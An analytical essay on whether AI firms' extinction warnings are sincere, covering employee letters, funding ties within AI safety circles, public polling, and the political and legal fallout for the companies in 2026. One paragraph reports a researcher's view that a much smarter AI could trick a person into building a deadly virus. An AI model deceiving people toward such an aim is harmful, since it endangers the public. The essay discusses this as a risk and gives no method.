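Far more employees have spoken up without resigning. In July 2026, more than 1,100 signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", two months before Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title. With so many signatories, the worry is hard to dismiss as the eccentricity of a few. But employees give up much less by signing a letter than by resigning. They also risk less if their boss agrees with the letter or if many others sign it. Comparing the signatories with colleagues who refused would be more revealing, because it could show whether employees with more shares were less willing to sign.

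### A shared culture

Critics reasonably answer that insiders and many of the academics who agree with them belong to the same community. Kohout draws on years of building and researching AI to argue in *Will AI really lead to human extinction?* (2026) that the industry's contradictions make more sense to someone who understands its ideologies. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, called the doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). He thinks they appeal to AI laboratories because they help recruit "certain types of folks".

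If he is right, employees are sincere partly because of how they were hired. A company that recruits by talking about the end of the world will employ many people who believe in it. When they later resign in alarm, they confirm that the recruitment worked but add little evidence that the world is in danger.

Funding also links the groups. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and regards AI as a leading threat to humanity. Open Philanthropy's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, was also an early donor to OpenAI. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that her team spent much of it on paying respondents, to reduce bias. This is a fair answer to the suggestion that she rigged the results, but it doesn't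 address the possibility that funders who fear extinction pay for surveys about extinction, while nobody pays for an equally large one about biased hiring software.

The culture explains the views of Anthropic's staff very well but the results of the AI Impacts survey poorly. Only about 10 per cent of the survey's respondents in 2023 said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had barely considered the subject gave the same median answer. They may still have absorbed the idea from the news, or like to think that their field matters.

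*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe, and attributed this to a lack of knowledge. Culture could equally explain it, since people who find the arguments silly don't read the literature. A survey can't show which explanation is right. One test would be to pay a random group of sceptical researchers to study the arguments and the best replies for a month, and see whether they changed their minds.

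Specialists in other fields can judge one part of the argument from outside the culture. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily make a virus able to wipe out humanity. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he compared the task to building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole model. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, finds it easy to imagine a much smarter AI tricking a person into making the virus for it.

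Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, concluded that safeguards currently prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that AI might transform the design of synthetic pathogens. They expected people to plan and carry out any attack with such pathogens. These findings, from researchers who don't sell chatbots, support concern about AI and biology but not the idea that AI would carry out an attack alone.

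### What the public believes

A majority of Americans had accepted the warnings' message before the alarm of 2026. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely. The figure was 63 per cent for AI advancing beyond human control. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) compares these results with another from the same poll, in which 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

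If the earlier theory is right that warnings help a company most when people are impressed but carry on as before, this combination suits a company very well. A simpler explanation is that the answers reflect weakly held opinions. "Somewhat likely" doesn't commit anyone to a number, and people often give pollsters opinions that they have never acted on and may have only just formed. The public's 53 per cent is a share of people, while the researchers' median of 10 per cent is a probability, so the two figures don't show that the public is five times as frightened.

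Experts and the public differ more clearly about AI's benefits. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 per cent of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults. If talk of danger also advertises AI's power to do good, it has not convinced most of the public of that benefit.

NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that 83 per cent of Americans in a poll by the AI Policy Institute wanted to regulate AI or slow its development, and that 65 per cent wanted American companies to pace themselves even if China would not agree to do the same. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and "regulate or slow" is broad enough that it might include both Amodei and someone who only wants labels on fake photographs. Even so, a majority this large is hard to attribute to wording alone.

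It suggests that people don't trust the companies to handle the problem themselves, but this is an inference, because none of these polls measured trust directly. No published poll appears to have asked whether AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products. A good question would let people answer that the companies overstate the danger, understate it (as Coxon believes), or describe it accurately. Pollsters could then see whether people who think the companies exaggerate are less afraid, and whether they are less likely to use the products.

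### The political and legal bill

By late 2026 the companies faced a proposal to ban superintelligence, opposition to data centres in the November elections, and a lawsuit that accused developers of knowingly building dangerous models. All three could cost them money, but the warnings contributed much more to some of them than to others.

The proposed ban owes the most to fear of catastrophe. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best human experts, and hardly anyone would want to outlaw it over electricity costs. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for a ban more forcefully than any executive, and the companies did not invent the argument. But campaigners can quote the head of Anthropic to show that cranks aren't the only people worried.

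People can oppose data centres without believing that AI will ever threaten anyone, because a data centre can raise power bills, use water and spoil a view. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption diverts attention from data centres and military AI. Yet data centres were an election issue within two months of the loudest warnings on record. This is some evidence against the distraction hypothesis, though the issue might have been bigger still if there had been fewer warnings that autumn.

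Concern about jobs probably added to the hostility, since jobs were the most effective theme in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. The companies' own statements may have hurt them here, because Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs was also a warning, though not about extinction. Unemployed graduates would notice the problem without him, but his forecast gives them a reason to blame AI companies.

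The warnings matter in the lawsuit because of the word "knowingly". Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can help show that a model was dangerous, and a lawyer could quote the developer's own warnings to show that the developer knew. A court may decide that a prediction about future superintelligence proves nothing about the model in question. Still, if developers designed the warnings as advertising, they also gave opposing lawyers useful material.

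The incidents may explain much of the timing. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, says that for most of the previous two years the doomers had seemed to be losing the argument, although they kept making it. It dates the change to the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in late July. Coxon's resignation came on top of that. Most people had gone about their business through years of warnings, which apparently became news only after an attack.

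National polls can't easily separate the effects of the warnings from those of the incidents because the two came so close together. Local comparisons could better isolate the effect of data centres. People across a state hear the same interviews and read about the same break-ins, but only some counties have a data centre planned nearby. If support for limits on AI rose by 4 points across the state and by 12 points in those counties (the figures are invented), the extra 8 points would probably come from concerns about power bills, noise and land. The remaining 4 would still have to be divided among the warnings, the break-ins and fear of job loss.
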